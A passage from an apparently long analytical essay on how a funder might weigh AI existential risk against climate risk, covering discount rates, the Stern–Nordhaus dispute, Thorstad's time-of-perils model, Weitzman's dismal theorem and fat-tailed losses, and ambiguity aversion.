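| **Kind of evidence** | Expert judgement and short trends, with no precedent | Physics and observation for warming; disputed statistics for economic damage | Ancient climates, models that omit war, and expert judgement |

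## Discount harms that fall at different dates

On Ord's dates, more than half of this century's AI risk falls within the next twelve years, while today's emissions will do damage for centuries. Comparing the two requires a weight for each year. Economists usually get these weights from a **discount rate**, the percentage by which the weight shrinks each year. At a constant rate r, a benefit t years away has a weight of e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. At 2% a year, a benefit 50 years away counts for 37% as much as the same benefit today.

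### The Ramsey rule

In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much a country should save, and economists still use his rule to choose a discount rate:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ (delta) is the rate of **pure time preference**, the amount by which wellbeing counts for less each year merely because it comes later. g is the growth rate of consumption per person, which is roughly what the average person has to live on. η (eta) measures how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer. An extra £100 does half as much good for someone with twice the income if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

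The rule follows from these definitions. After t years of growth, people are e^(gt) times as rich, so an extra pound does e^(−ηgt) times as much good as it would today. Multiplying by e^(−δt) for pure time preference gives a total weight of e^(−(δ + ηg)t), which declines at the rate δ + ηg.

Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, describes a thought experiment for choosing η in which you carry money in a leaky bucket from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000. If you would accept a leak of up to 60%, your η is 1, and if you would accept up to 84%, it is 2. A higher η means more concern for whoever is poorer. If growth continues, the poorer people are the ones alive now, so a high η also means giving up less for the future.

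### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute about these numbers began with the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. Its lead author, the economist Nicholas Stern, set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. In a 2008 book, the American economist William Nordhaus set δ at 1%, η at 2 and g at 2%, which gives 5%. Stern called for immediate deep cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus wanted modest cuts that would become steeper over time.

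Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, tested how much of the disagreement came from discounting. In his own model of the climate and the economy, pure time preference started at 3% a year, η was 1, and the best carbon price for 2005 was $17 per ton of carbon. When he lowered pure time preference to 0.1% and changed nothing else, the price rose to $159. When he also raised η to 2.25, so that the model again matched real interest rates, the price fell to about $20.

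That last run shows that a funder can agree with Stern that future people matter as much as we do and still end up close to Nordhaus, by holding that extra income does little for the rich. In the published version, *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) attributes Stern's conclusions to a near-zero rate "combined with a specific utility function", meaning the choice of η.

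Nordhaus also thought Stern's approach would make people today pay to help richer people in the future. On the Review's growth forecast, consumption per person would rise from $7,600 in 2006 to $94,000 in 2200, and severe climate damage would reduce that to $81,000. In another example, scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. On Stern's assumptions, it would be worth paying 15% of a year's world consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it. The figure is so large because the loss never ends and the weight on future welfare shrinks by only 0.1% a year, which means it takes 693 years to halve. Nordhaus called this absurd. Someone who cares about the distant future might accept it in principle, but nobody can forecast the economy of 2200 to within 0.01%.

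### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey thought that pure time preference should be zero, and many philosophers agree, including Derek Parfit and John Broome. They argue that the date of an experience does not affect how good or bad it is. Curing a headache does the same good in 2086 as in 2026 if the person and the pain are the same.

Greaves sets out further arguments against pure time preference. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, that her life would go slightly better in the next, and that nobody else would be affected. Her living later seems obviously the better outcome, yet a positive δ can rank it as worse. Pure time preference also has strange implications if it applies to the past. At 1% a year, a death 500 years ago would count about 150 times as much as a death today. Discounting only the future avoids this but makes people inconsistent, because they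 can make a choice on Monday knowing that they will regret it on Wednesday without having learned anything new.

The economist Kenneth Arrow defended a positive rate by arguing that morality lets people favour those close to them. He also calculated that, under plausible conditions, a zero rate would require the present generation to save more than two thirds of its income. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen replied that future wellbeing can be as valuable as ours even if we have no duty to maximise total wellbeing. Their reply is especially strong for a donor choosing between AI and climate work, because the donor has already decided how much to give, so excessive sacrifice isn't a concern, and most of the people who would benefit are strangers either way.

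### The case for market rates

Nordhaus and others prefer to take the discount rate from financial markets rather than from ethics, partly because of opportunity cost. At a return of 5% a year, £100 invested today grows to about £1,150 in 50 years. If a climate project turns the same £100 into only £500 of benefits by then, future people would do better with the investment. Greaves points out that this compares two ways of helping the future, so the climate project could still be better than spending the £100 on ourselves. The comparison also assumes that somebody will leave the money invested and hand it over to future people.

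Market rates can also be defended as democratic, because they reflect how much people choose to save. Nordhaus accused Stern of taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner". But people's savings mostly show how they treat their own later years, and people not yet born can't take part in the market. For a government, the choice between these views depends on whether it serves only its present citizens or is also a trustee for later ones. A private foundation doesn't represent voters, so it has less reason to use the market rate.

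### Rates that fall over time

Nobody knows how fast economies will grow, and economists still disagree about δ. In 1998 Martin Weitzman argued that this uncertainty alone should make the discount rate fall over time. His method averages the weights that the possible rates give to a future harm, rather than the rates themselves.

Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. For year 10, the two weights are 0.90 and 0.61, and their average of 0.76 is the weight a single rate of 2.8% would give. For year 60, the weights are 0.55 and 0.05, and their average of 0.30 corresponds to a rate of 2.0%. By year 200, the equivalent rate falls to 1.35%, because the weight at 5% is almost zero and the 1% rate determines nearly all of the average.

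The economist Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that an equally natural method, which compares values at the end of a project instead of the start, makes the rate rise. According to Greaves, most economists who have since worked on the puzzle think something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, though they disagree about why.

The consultancy Oxera proposed a schedule of falling discount rates for the British government in 2002, in *Social time preference rate for use in long term discounting*. The rate is 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3.0% up to year 75 and 2.5% up to year 125, and eventually falls to 1.0%. One drawback is that planners may want to reverse their own decisions even if they have learned nothing new, because the rate for a given year rises as that year gets closer.

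### What the experts recommend

In *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked academics who had published on discounting what rate they would use for public projects with effects across generations. The 185 who gave numbers recommended rates from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. Yet 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%, and more than three quarters would accept 2%.

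The experts agreed much less about pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5%, and a minority with high answers pulled the mean up to 1.1%. Most did not simply apply the Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own inputs into the rule, the average result was 3.5%, but the experts recommended 2.3% on average.

Their comments explain some of the gap. Future growth may be low, and extra income would help most if it is, so a cautious planner uses a lower rate. Gollier estimates that this lowers the rate by about one percentage point on average worldwide. Natural goods such as clean air may also become scarcer, and so more valuable, as manufactured goods become more plentiful. Experts who raised that point recommended rates about one percentage point lower than those who didn't.

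### How much the rate changes this choice

Suppose AI would do a certain amount of harm 10 years from now and climate change would do the same amount 60 years from now. At a constant discount rate r, the earlier harm has e^(50r) times the weight of the later one.

| Annual rate | Where it comes from | Weight of a harm in year 10, if year 60 counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Stern, for wellbeing | 1.05 |
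| 0.5% | Median pure time preference in the expert survey | 1.3 |
| 1.4% | Stern, for income | 2.0 |
| 2% | Median recommended rate in the expert survey | 2.7 |
| 4% | Low end of the range in most other climate studies of the time | 7.4 |
| 5% | Nordhaus's 2008 inputs | 12.2 |

Oxera's falling schedule gives 4.8. The choice of rate can therefore change the comparison by a factor of about twelve, which is less than the thirtyfold range in serious estimates of how likely a catastrophe is once transformative AI arrives. The rate matters much more for slower harms. If an ice sheet collapsed in 2200, a 4% rate would give an equal harm in year 10 about 700 times the weight of the collapse, while a 0.1% rate would give it only 1.2 times the weight.

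### Lost income and lost lives

These rates should not apply to every kind of harm. After 60 years of growth at 1.3%, a person in 2086 will be about 2.2 times as rich as a similar person today. With an η of 1, losing £100 to warming will hurt them less than half as much, and the growth term accounts for this. The growth term should not apply if warming kills them, because being richer doesn't make a life less worth living, and probably makes it better. The death should therefore have a weight of e^(−δt), with no deduction for growth.

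The same result holds when governments put a price on saving lives, if that price rises exactly as fast as real income and η is 1. The increase then cancels the growth term and leaves only δ. American agencies raise the price as real incomes grow.

The growth term is even less suitable for extinction. The Ramsey rule applies to small changes in income along a path of growth that continues either way. Extinction would end that path, so the loss is greater the richer people would have become. Ng (2016), in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, argues that strong action on climate may be justified for this reason even with a consumption discount rate of about 5%.

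Most studies express income lost to climate damage as a percentage of output, and a 1% loss in 2086 is a larger sum than a 1% loss in 2036. Applying the full discount rate to a fixed percentage loss would therefore make later damage look too small. If η is 1, the growth in the sum exactly offsets the growth term in the discount rate, so on Stern's figures the earlier loss has only 1.05 times the weight of the later one. On Nordhaus's 2008 figures, it has 4.5 times the weight.

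Average growth figures also don't show who bears the damage. Climate change does the most harm in poor countries, and a farmer there in 2086 may still be poorer than a European donor is today. If the farmer has a fifth of the donor's present income and η is 1, an extra pound does five times as much good for the farmer as it would for the donor. Giving more weight to poorer people's losses generally means discounting future losses, but in this case it would mean giving the farmer's loss more weight.

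For the recoverable account, a discount rate of about 2% is reasonable for ordinary sums of money, with a correction when the victims are poor. For deaths and existential loss, δ should be close to zero.

### Survival as a discount

Stern accepted the argument for zero pure time preference, but added 0.1% a year to the discount rate because something other than climate change might wipe out humanity, leaving nobody to benefit. Over a century, that rate implies a 9.5% chance of extinction, which happens to be close to the 9% AI risk that follows from Ord's dates and a 10% chance of catastrophe after arrival.

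A constant hazard rate has the same mathematical effect as impatience, since the chance of surviving t years at a hazard of h a year is about e^(−ht). Leaving the allowance in δ after estimating survival year by year therefore counts the same danger twice. Over 60 years, the AI figures just mentioned give humanity about a 92% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, and Stern's allowance gives a 94% chance of survival. Multiplying the two makes the small mistake of lowering the chance to 87%.

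The British government's allowance for "catastrophic risk" would have a much bigger effect. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) gives the official formula as r = δ + L + μg, where μ corresponds to η and L is the allowance, set at 1% a year. Over 60 years, that 1% alone reduces the weight to 55%. Adding a separate survival factor would reduce it to about 50%.

It is better to keep the survival factor and set the allowance to zero. A constant 0.1% implies only a 1.2% chance of extinction in the first twelve years, whereas Ord's dates imply about a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe. A constant rate also treats extinction as something nobody can influence, although the spending is meant to make it less likely. And if the hazard stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would have only a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years. The value of the future therefore depends heavily on whether the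 hazard persists or fades.

### When danger does not make prevention more valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad used a simple model, which he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, to show how much depends on this. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, assumes that each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and that the chance of extinction is the same in every century. Call that chance h, and let V be the expected value of the whole future. With probability 1 − h, humanity gets through this century, gains v, and then faces the same prospects again:

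V = (1 − h)(v + V)

Rearranging gives v + V = v/h, which is the value of getting through this century. Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of survival rises by fh, so the gain is:

fh × v/h = fv

The level of risk cancels out because, when the risk is higher, halving it raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future is shorter. If the risk is 20% a century, surviving this century is worth five centuries of value. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, for a gain of half a century. If the risk is 2%, survival is worth fifty centuries, but halving the risk adds only one percentage point, so the gain is again half a century.

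Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less in a more dangerous world. A one-point cut is worth half a century if the risk is 2% per century, but a twentieth of a century if it is 20%. Someone who expects a 20% risk in every century should therefore value a one-point cut in AI risk only as much as preventing climate change from making this century 5% worse.

Some changes to the model raise these values. If each century is better than the last by a constant amount, the gain becomes fv/h, so a 10% cut is worth half a century when h is 20%. Cutting the risk by 10% in this and every future century is worth only slightly more, five ninths of a century. Neither change makes prevention astronomically valuable for someone who thinks the risk is high and permanent.

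### The time of perils

A temporary danger gives a very different answer. The "time of perils" is the idea, often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, that humanity faces high risk now but will be much safer if it survives. Suppose the danger lasts for one century and the risk then drops to a lower level, l. Getting through this century is now worth v/l, and the gain from cutting its risk becomes:

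fh × v/l = fv × (h/l)

If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth twenty centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the danger is permanent. Greater danger now makes prevention more valuable, but the value also depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. In Thorstad's calculations, the same cut is worth 16 centuries if the high risk lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and only 0.1 if it lasts fifty. If the later risk is 1% instead of 0.1%, the 16 centuries drop to 1.6.

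In Thorstad's example, someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend should do almost anything to survive until Monday, but someone who faces the same daily chance for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time. Ng also found that a higher chance of extinction can raise or lower the willingness to prevent it. In Ng's example, the more likely a house is to catch fire, the less sense it makes to redecorate and the more sense it makes to clear a firebreak.

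In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass. People think the risk is high because of new technology, and later technology will be more powerful still. Hopes that humanity will become wiser lack detail. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural disasters this century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. Thorstad takes this argument more seriously, but objects that Aschenbrenner attributes the danger to consumption, when most of it comes from new technology, and assumes that societies will spend their money well.

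Thorstad leaves out the argument that matters most here, that AI itself might end the time of perils. If the world came through the arrival of transformative AI safely, it might have AI that could manage the other risks, perhaps by placing civilisation under a single authority. He says only that the question is too large for a paper.

As a rough calculation, suppose AI carries a 9% existential risk this century and none afterwards, and a project cuts that risk by a tenth. If all other existential risks come to 0.1% a century, the project is worth about nine centuries of value. If engineered pandemics instead pose a 3% risk every century, which is Ord's estimate for the next hundred years, it is worth about 0.3 centuries. The project's value is therefore very large only if the danger from AI is brief and later centuries are also safe from other existential risks.

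A fall in later risk would also raise the value of preventing an existential climate catastrophe, because humanity would gain the same long future by avoiding either an AI catastrophe or a climate one. The comparison between existential AI risk and existential climate risk would therefore change little. But preventing extinction would become more valuable relative to preventing recoverable harm, which makes up most of climate change's expected damage.

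### Preventing catastrophe for people alive today

Someone who distrusts all these far-future figures can leave them out and still find a strong case for prevention. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider a package of American spending on pandemics, nuclear war and AI, costing less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.

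Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of saving a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that all the benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it at 7% a year, the highest rate that the US government's regulatory office told agencies to use. That leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who were already alive in 2025. With inputs they consider more realistic, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

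The figure of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest input because it rests on their judgement, not measurement. But the package would still break even at 0.062 points. Most of the money would go to defence against pandemics, and no more than $10 billion to AI safety and governance. On the same assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe over the decade by 1 in 65,000.

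The result holds at a 7% discount rate because the benefit comes within ten years. If the same $1.27 trillion arrived in 60 years, a 7% rate would reduce it to $22 billion, and even a 2% rate would leave $387 billion, slightly less than the cost. Those figures understate the benefit of preventing the later catastrophe, since the official value of a life would rise with incomes. A calculation that counts only people alive today would favour the near risk even without discounting, because few of today's adults will be alive in 60 years.

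## Account for very large and poorly known losses

The value of work on a risk depends on the expected loss, which is the average of all possible losses weighted by their probabilities. The worst outcomes are the hardest to estimate, but an analysis can safely leave them out only if their probability falls much faster than their severity rises.

A distribution has a **fat tail** when extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. Deaths in wars are an example, since a few enormous wars account for a large share of the total. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

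The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is:

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a fatter tail. If α is 1.1, doubling x makes a loss larger than x only 2.1 times less likely, so the probability falls barely faster than the loss grows. If α is above 1, the worst fraction p of outcomes contributes p^(1 − 1/α) of the expected loss.

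| Tail exponent | Share of expected loss from the worst 1% of outcomes | Share from the worst one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 28% |

With an exponent of 1.1, the worst one-in-a-million outcomes account for more than a quarter of the expected loss, but a computer simulation that samples 10,000 possible futures has only about a 1% chance of including any of them. If the exponent is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite.

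### Why warming might have a fat tail

**Climate sensitivity** is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Without feedbacks it would be about 1.2°C. Feedbacks raise it, for example because warming melts ice, and the darker water underneath absorbs more sunlight. If f is the total strength of the feedbacks, then:

sensitivity = 1.2 / (1 − f)

A feedback strength of 0.6 gives 3°C of warming, 0.7 gives 4°C, 0.8 gives 6°C and 0.9 gives 12°C. Because equal increases in feedback strength produce larger and larger increases in warming, a modest, symmetrical uncertainty about feedbacks becomes an uncertainty about temperature that is skewed toward higher temperatures.

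In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) averaged the upper ends of 22 studies and got a 5% chance that climate sensitivity is above 7°C. He then added 0.067 to the feedback strength to account for carbon that thawing soils might release, which raised the 7°C figure to 11.5°C. After rounding, he assumed a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries, and a 1% chance that it would cause more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain", and his argument rests on that uncertainty.

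### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is about how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption for people two centuries from now. Let C be future consumption, after climate damage, as a multiple of today's, and let y be the natural logarithm of C. A y of 0 means consumption has not changed, and a y of −1 means it has fallen to 37% of today's level.

Suppose y follows a bell curve. If researchers knew how wide the curve was, very bad outcomes would be so improbable that they would hardly affect the average. But the width depends on things like climate sensitivity, which researchers must infer from limited data. Averaging over all the widths that fit the data gives Student's t-distribution, which has a fatter tail. More data make this tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it, because disasters are too rare for anyone to observe many.

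The result also depends on how much people value consumption when they have very little. Weitzman used a standard utility function, a formula for the wellbeing people get from consumption, with the same η as in the Ramsey rule. The value of an extra unit of consumption is C^(−η), or e^(−ηy). If η is above 1, wellbeing itself also falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Suppose η is 2 and the probability of an outcome falls with the tenth power of its distance from zero. Moving from y = −10 to y = −20 makes an outcome about a thousand times less likely, but makes an extra unit of consumption 485 million times more valuable. Worse outcomes keep adding more to the average, so the expected value of the extra unit is infinite. Taken literally, this means people should give up almost everything they have to reduce the risk.

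A discount rate can't make an infinite expected loss finite, because any positive fraction of infinity is still infinite. Weitzman therefore thought the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over discounting might matter less than how economists treat catastrophes. He didn't recommend spending all the world's income on the climate, and he later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics (Weitzman, 2011).

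At y = −10 in that example, people consume about one 22,000th of what they do today. Everyone would have died long before consumption fell that far, so the infinity comes from treating ever deeper poverty as ever worse, with no point at which everyone is dead and the loss is complete.

### Putting a limit on the loss

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, illustrated the problem with an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the standard utility function, if an impact would reduce consumption to zero, people should pay that amount however improbable the impact is. Real societies accept tiny risks of total disaster when prevention would be ruinously expensive, so it makes sense to treat the end of civilisation as an extremely large but finite loss.

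Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, calculated the effect of such a limit. He compared two distributions for warming this century, both with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 10°C is 0.7% in the thin-tailed distribution and 4.1% in the fat-tailed one. He assumed that T degrees of warming reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, and that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising at some temperature. The assumed loss of consumption is much larger than in most economic models. The table uses his formulas with η = 2 and sets the value of an extra unit of consumption without warming to 1.

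| Warming at which the value of an extra unit stops rising | Expected value with the thin tail | Expected value with the fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a limit at 6°C, the case for cutting emissions is stronger under the thin-tailed distribution, because it gives a higher chance of moderate warming. A funder therefore needs to consider the chance of a very bad outcome and the size of the loss, as well as whether the tail is fat. A thin-tailed distribution can still justify expensive insurance.

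Weitzman had anticipated this reply. He agreed that a limit removes the infinity, but argued that the answer then depends on where the limit goes, which nobody knows. He based his own limit on how much people pay to avoid a small risk of death. Let λ be that value, expressed as a multiple of annual consumption, and let q be the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If η is 2 and there is no discounting, the largest share of consumption worth giving up to remove the risk is:

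qλ / (1 + qλ)

Studies of individual choices suggest a λ of about 100, meaning a typical person would give up 1% of consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Weitzman thought the right figure for civilisation was probably much higher. Avoiding a 0.5% chance of catastrophe would justify giving up 33% of consumption if λ is 100, and 83% if it is 1,000. Both answers are finite, but they would lead to very different budgets.

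Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the criticisms of the theorem and found the one about the utility function the most convincing. He suggested a smoother utility function that stays finite at zero consumption. Its results are extremely sensitive to one parameter when that parameter is small, but fairly stable once it is about 1 or more. Someone still has to choose the parameter, which amounts to deciding how bad a catastrophe would be. Millner also showed that polling people about their own attitudes might not settle that choice, because even if every individual puts a finite value on disaster, adding up their preferences can give an infinite one when a tiny minority is extremely averse to risk.

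### Whether the tail is fat enough

Nordhaus also asked whether real disasters have tails fat enough for the theorem. In a simplified version where consumption itself has a Pareto tail with exponent k, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite as long as η is less than k + 1. He estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found it was about 4.2 for all declines of at least 15% and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. He took 3 as a representative value. The expected value would then be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he considered implausibly high.

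This evidence is weaker than it looks. With the exponent for the worst declines, an η above 3.4 would be enough, and Pindyck gives 1.5 to 4 as the range in the economic literature. The declines were also national, so the affected countries could trade with and borrow from a world that was still functioning, and their people could flee to it. This leaves open how fast the probability of a global collapse falls with its severity. The evidence does show that very deep declines can come from war and political breakdown as well as from nature. Only one of the 25 large natural disasters that Nordhaus checked coincided with one of the worst economic declines. That decline was in Iran, and he attributed it to the revolution.

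Time limits the tail too. High climate sensitivity takes longer to have its full effect because the oceans warm slowly. Millner used a simple formula for warming t years after carbon dioxide suddenly doubles:

T(t) = S × (1 − e^(−K√t / S))

S is the climate sensitivity and K is a constant. If K is 0.5, a sensitivity of 3°C gives 2.4°C of warming after a century, and a sensitivity of 20°C gives 4.4°C. Warming after a century can't exceed 5°C, however high the sensitivity. The most extreme temperatures therefore come only after people have had a long time to respond.

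Millner did not think this was enough to reject the theorem, because consumption could reach zero at a temperature that the planet might eventually reach. Many economic models keep consumption above zero at any temperature, and he pointed out that this includes the boiling point of blood. With the standard utility function and an η of at least 1, any chance of zero consumption makes the expected loss infinite again. A limit on warming therefore keeps the expected loss finite only if there is also a sensible limit on the loss itself.

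In *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2022), the economists David Anthoff and Richard Tol examined how fat the tail is in estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more tonne of emissions. Two of the three economic models they used did not support the theorem. The third supported it at low discount rates, and the wider literature gave it qualified support.

### What later climate research changed

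Nordhaus objected that Weitzman had averaged the upper ends of the studies when he should have combined their evidence. If two independent studies each find a sensitivity of 7°C unlikely, together they make it even less likely. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change combined evidence from the temperature record, ancient climates and physical processes such as cloud formation. Its best estimate was still 3°C, but the range it gave at least a two in three chance of containing the true value narrowed from 2–4.5°C in its 2007 report to 2.5–4°C. It gave at least a 90% chance of a value between 2°C and 5°C.

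The panel could not rule out a climate sensitivity above 5°C, but it considered very high values less likely than Weitzman assumed. Adding his allowance for thawing soils to a sensitivity of 5°C gives about 7°C, well below his 11.5°C. His 1% chance of 20°C should no longer affect funding decisions.

Research has done much less to narrow estimates of the damage from a given amount of warming. Weitzman compared two possible formulas for the share of consumption that remains after warming of T°C, 1/(1 + aT²) and e^(−aT²), where the constant a is set to match damage at low temperatures. If both give a 2.5% loss at 2.5°C, their results are still close at 10°C, with losses of 29% and 33%. At 20°C the losses are 62% and 80%, so people have about twice as much left to consume under the first formula. Data from today's climate cannot show which formula is better.

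The disagreement matters at lower temperatures too. Millner reports that Nordhaus's economic model predicts a 6.5% loss of output at 5°C of warming, and notes that the last ice age was only about 5°C colder than today. Another widely used model can produce a complete economic collapse even with a climate sensitivity of 3°C. A funder therefore can't rule out catastrophic climate losses by relying on the narrower range for sensitivity. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how societies would cope with warming, including the famines and wars that Kemp and colleagues wanted scientists to study.

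### Why AI extinction risk is different

Climate damage varies with the amount of warming, so uncertainty about warming can increase the expected loss even if the average forecast stays the same. If damage rises with the square of warming, a certain 3°C does 9 units of damage. An even chance of 1.5°C or 4.5°C does 11.25 units on average, because the hotter case adds more damage than the cooler one avoids.

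If extinction from AI would cause a loss L and has probability p, the expected loss is p × L. A funder who is unsure about p should use its average. For example, a funder who thinks 1% and 19% are equally likely has the same expected loss as one who is confident that p is 10%. Because p can't exceed 100%, uncertainty about it can't make the expected loss infinite.

The average can still depend mostly on a pessimistic minority. Suppose a funder gives 90% weight to people who put the risk at 1%, and 10% weight to people who put it at 30%. The average is 3.9%, and more than three quarters of it comes from the second group. A funder who used only the most common estimate, 1%, would ignore most of the expected loss.

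The spread around the average affects the value of further research. If p is known to be 10%, more research on p has no value, but if it could be 1% or 19%, finding out which might change where the money should go. The spread also matters to people who dislike unknown probabilities for their own sake.

AI disasters in the recoverable account are not all-or-nothing, and their losses could have a fat tail just as climate damage can.

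The size of the loss from extinction is also uncertain. Millner points out that Weitzman's method implicitly averages wellbeing over whoever is alive, which makes little sense for an event that leaves nobody alive. He would instead add up the amount by which each person's wellbeing exceeds a fixed level. Whichever method a funder chooses, the loss from extinction is the same whether AI or climate change causes it.

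### Fat tails on both sides

Someone who uses the dismal theorem to argue for climate spending has to allow the same argument for spending on AI risk. Weitzman himself included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of possible disasters comparable to climate change, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement". Pindyck noted that other catastrophes might be as likely as a climate catastrophe and arrive sooner, with less warning, though he did not mention AI.

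Weitzman thought climate change was the most worrying of these risks, though he conceded that this might be "little more than raw intuition". He supported this view by comparing climate change with two risks for which knowledge from outside the model suggests that the danger is limited. Genetically modified crops worried him less because countless mutations have already gone through natural selection, and the fittest have survived, so crops designed for traits people want are unlikely to compete with wild plants or alter their genes. Asteroids worried him less because astronomers know a lot about their orbits and past impacts.

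We have less evidence about extreme outcomes from AI than from climate change. Scientists can study ancient periods when the Earth was much hotter, but nobody has observed a society living alongside machines far more capable than people. By Weitzman's test, the case for caution is therefore at least as strong for AI.

His formula for a limited loss gives a rough comparison. With a λ of 100, removing a 9% existential risk from AI this century would justify giving up 90% of consumption, and removing Ord's 0.1% risk from climate change would justify giving up 9%. These are upper limits, not proposed budgets, and a funder can't assess them separately. Pindyck gives the example of twelve risks that would each be worth 10% of income to avoid, so paying to avoid them all would take 120%. He later developed this problem with the economist Ian Martin. But if extinction is equally bad from either cause,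 the comparison depends on the probability of each and how far work can reduce it.

### Measured risks and judged risks

Climate scientists can test their models against data from thermometers, satellites and ice cores, and correct the models when they are wrong. People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have no past cases to check their estimates against. Many people conclude that money should go to the risk that science understands better.

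That conclusion is only partly right, because those measurements support the forecasts of warming but not Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 existential risk from climate change. His estimate depends on judgements about war and political collapse, much as the AI estimates depend on judgements about how people will use and control machines. The difference in certainty is therefore large between AI risk and recoverable climate harm, but much smaller between the two existential risks.

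Some people would also give extra weight to uncertainty itself. **Ambiguity aversion** is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, although they have no reason to think either colour is less common in the second.

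One ambiguity-averse rule is to judge each option by the worst probabilities that are still plausible. Suppose AI risk is either 1% or 30%, with equal weight on each. A funder can pay for a project that cuts this risk by one part in 200 or one that removes a climate risk of 0.1%. On average, the AI project removes about 0.08 percentage points of risk, so the climate project is better. In the worst case, where AI risk is 30%, the AI project removes 0.15 points, so it is better under this rule.

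The same rule favours the climate project if the funder isn't sure that the AI project would work at all, because in the worst case that project prevents nothing. Ambiguity aversion therefore does not settle which risk should get the money. People who say that uncertainty favours AI usually mean uncertainty about the risk itself, while those who say it favours climate usually mean uncertainty about whether the AI project would work.

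Ambiguity aversion is also controversial as a principle. Many statisticians think a rational person should act on the best probability they can form. Weitzman thought his theorem made ambiguity aversion unnecessary for open-ended disasters, because uncertainty about the width of a distribution already increases the expected loss. His argument does not apply to an all-or-nothing event, where ambiguity aversion would be an extra preference. For a donor trying to help other people, the average probability is the better basis for the main calculation, with the worst-case rule as a check.

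### Shrinking speculative estimates

Another response to weak evidence is to trust it less. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors should not take rough estimates of a charity's value literally, even if those estimates are right on average. They should start with a sceptical **prior**, an expectation based on how good projects usually are, and adjust it only as far as the evidence justifies. A rough calculation that gives an astonishing result is more likely to contain a large error than one that gives an ordinary result.

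Suppose a typical project has a value of 1, and most projects fall within a factor of ten of that. A rough estimate puts an AI project at 1,000, with a typical error of a factor of 100. A better estimate puts a climate project at 10, with a typical error of about a factor of 3. If the values and the errors both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the AI estimate should keep a fifth of its distance from the typical value on that scale, and the climate estimate four fifths. The AI project then falls from 1,000 to about 4 and the climate project from 10 to about 6, so the climate project looks slightly better.

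Those figures are medians, though, and a donor who wants to do the most good on average needs the mean. The AI project's value remains much more uncertain, with some chance of being extremely high, so its mean is about 33, compared with 11 for the climate project. Shrinking has reduced AI's advantage from a hundredfold to threefold. A prior with a thinner tail could reverse that advantage, and there is little evidence about what the tail should look like.

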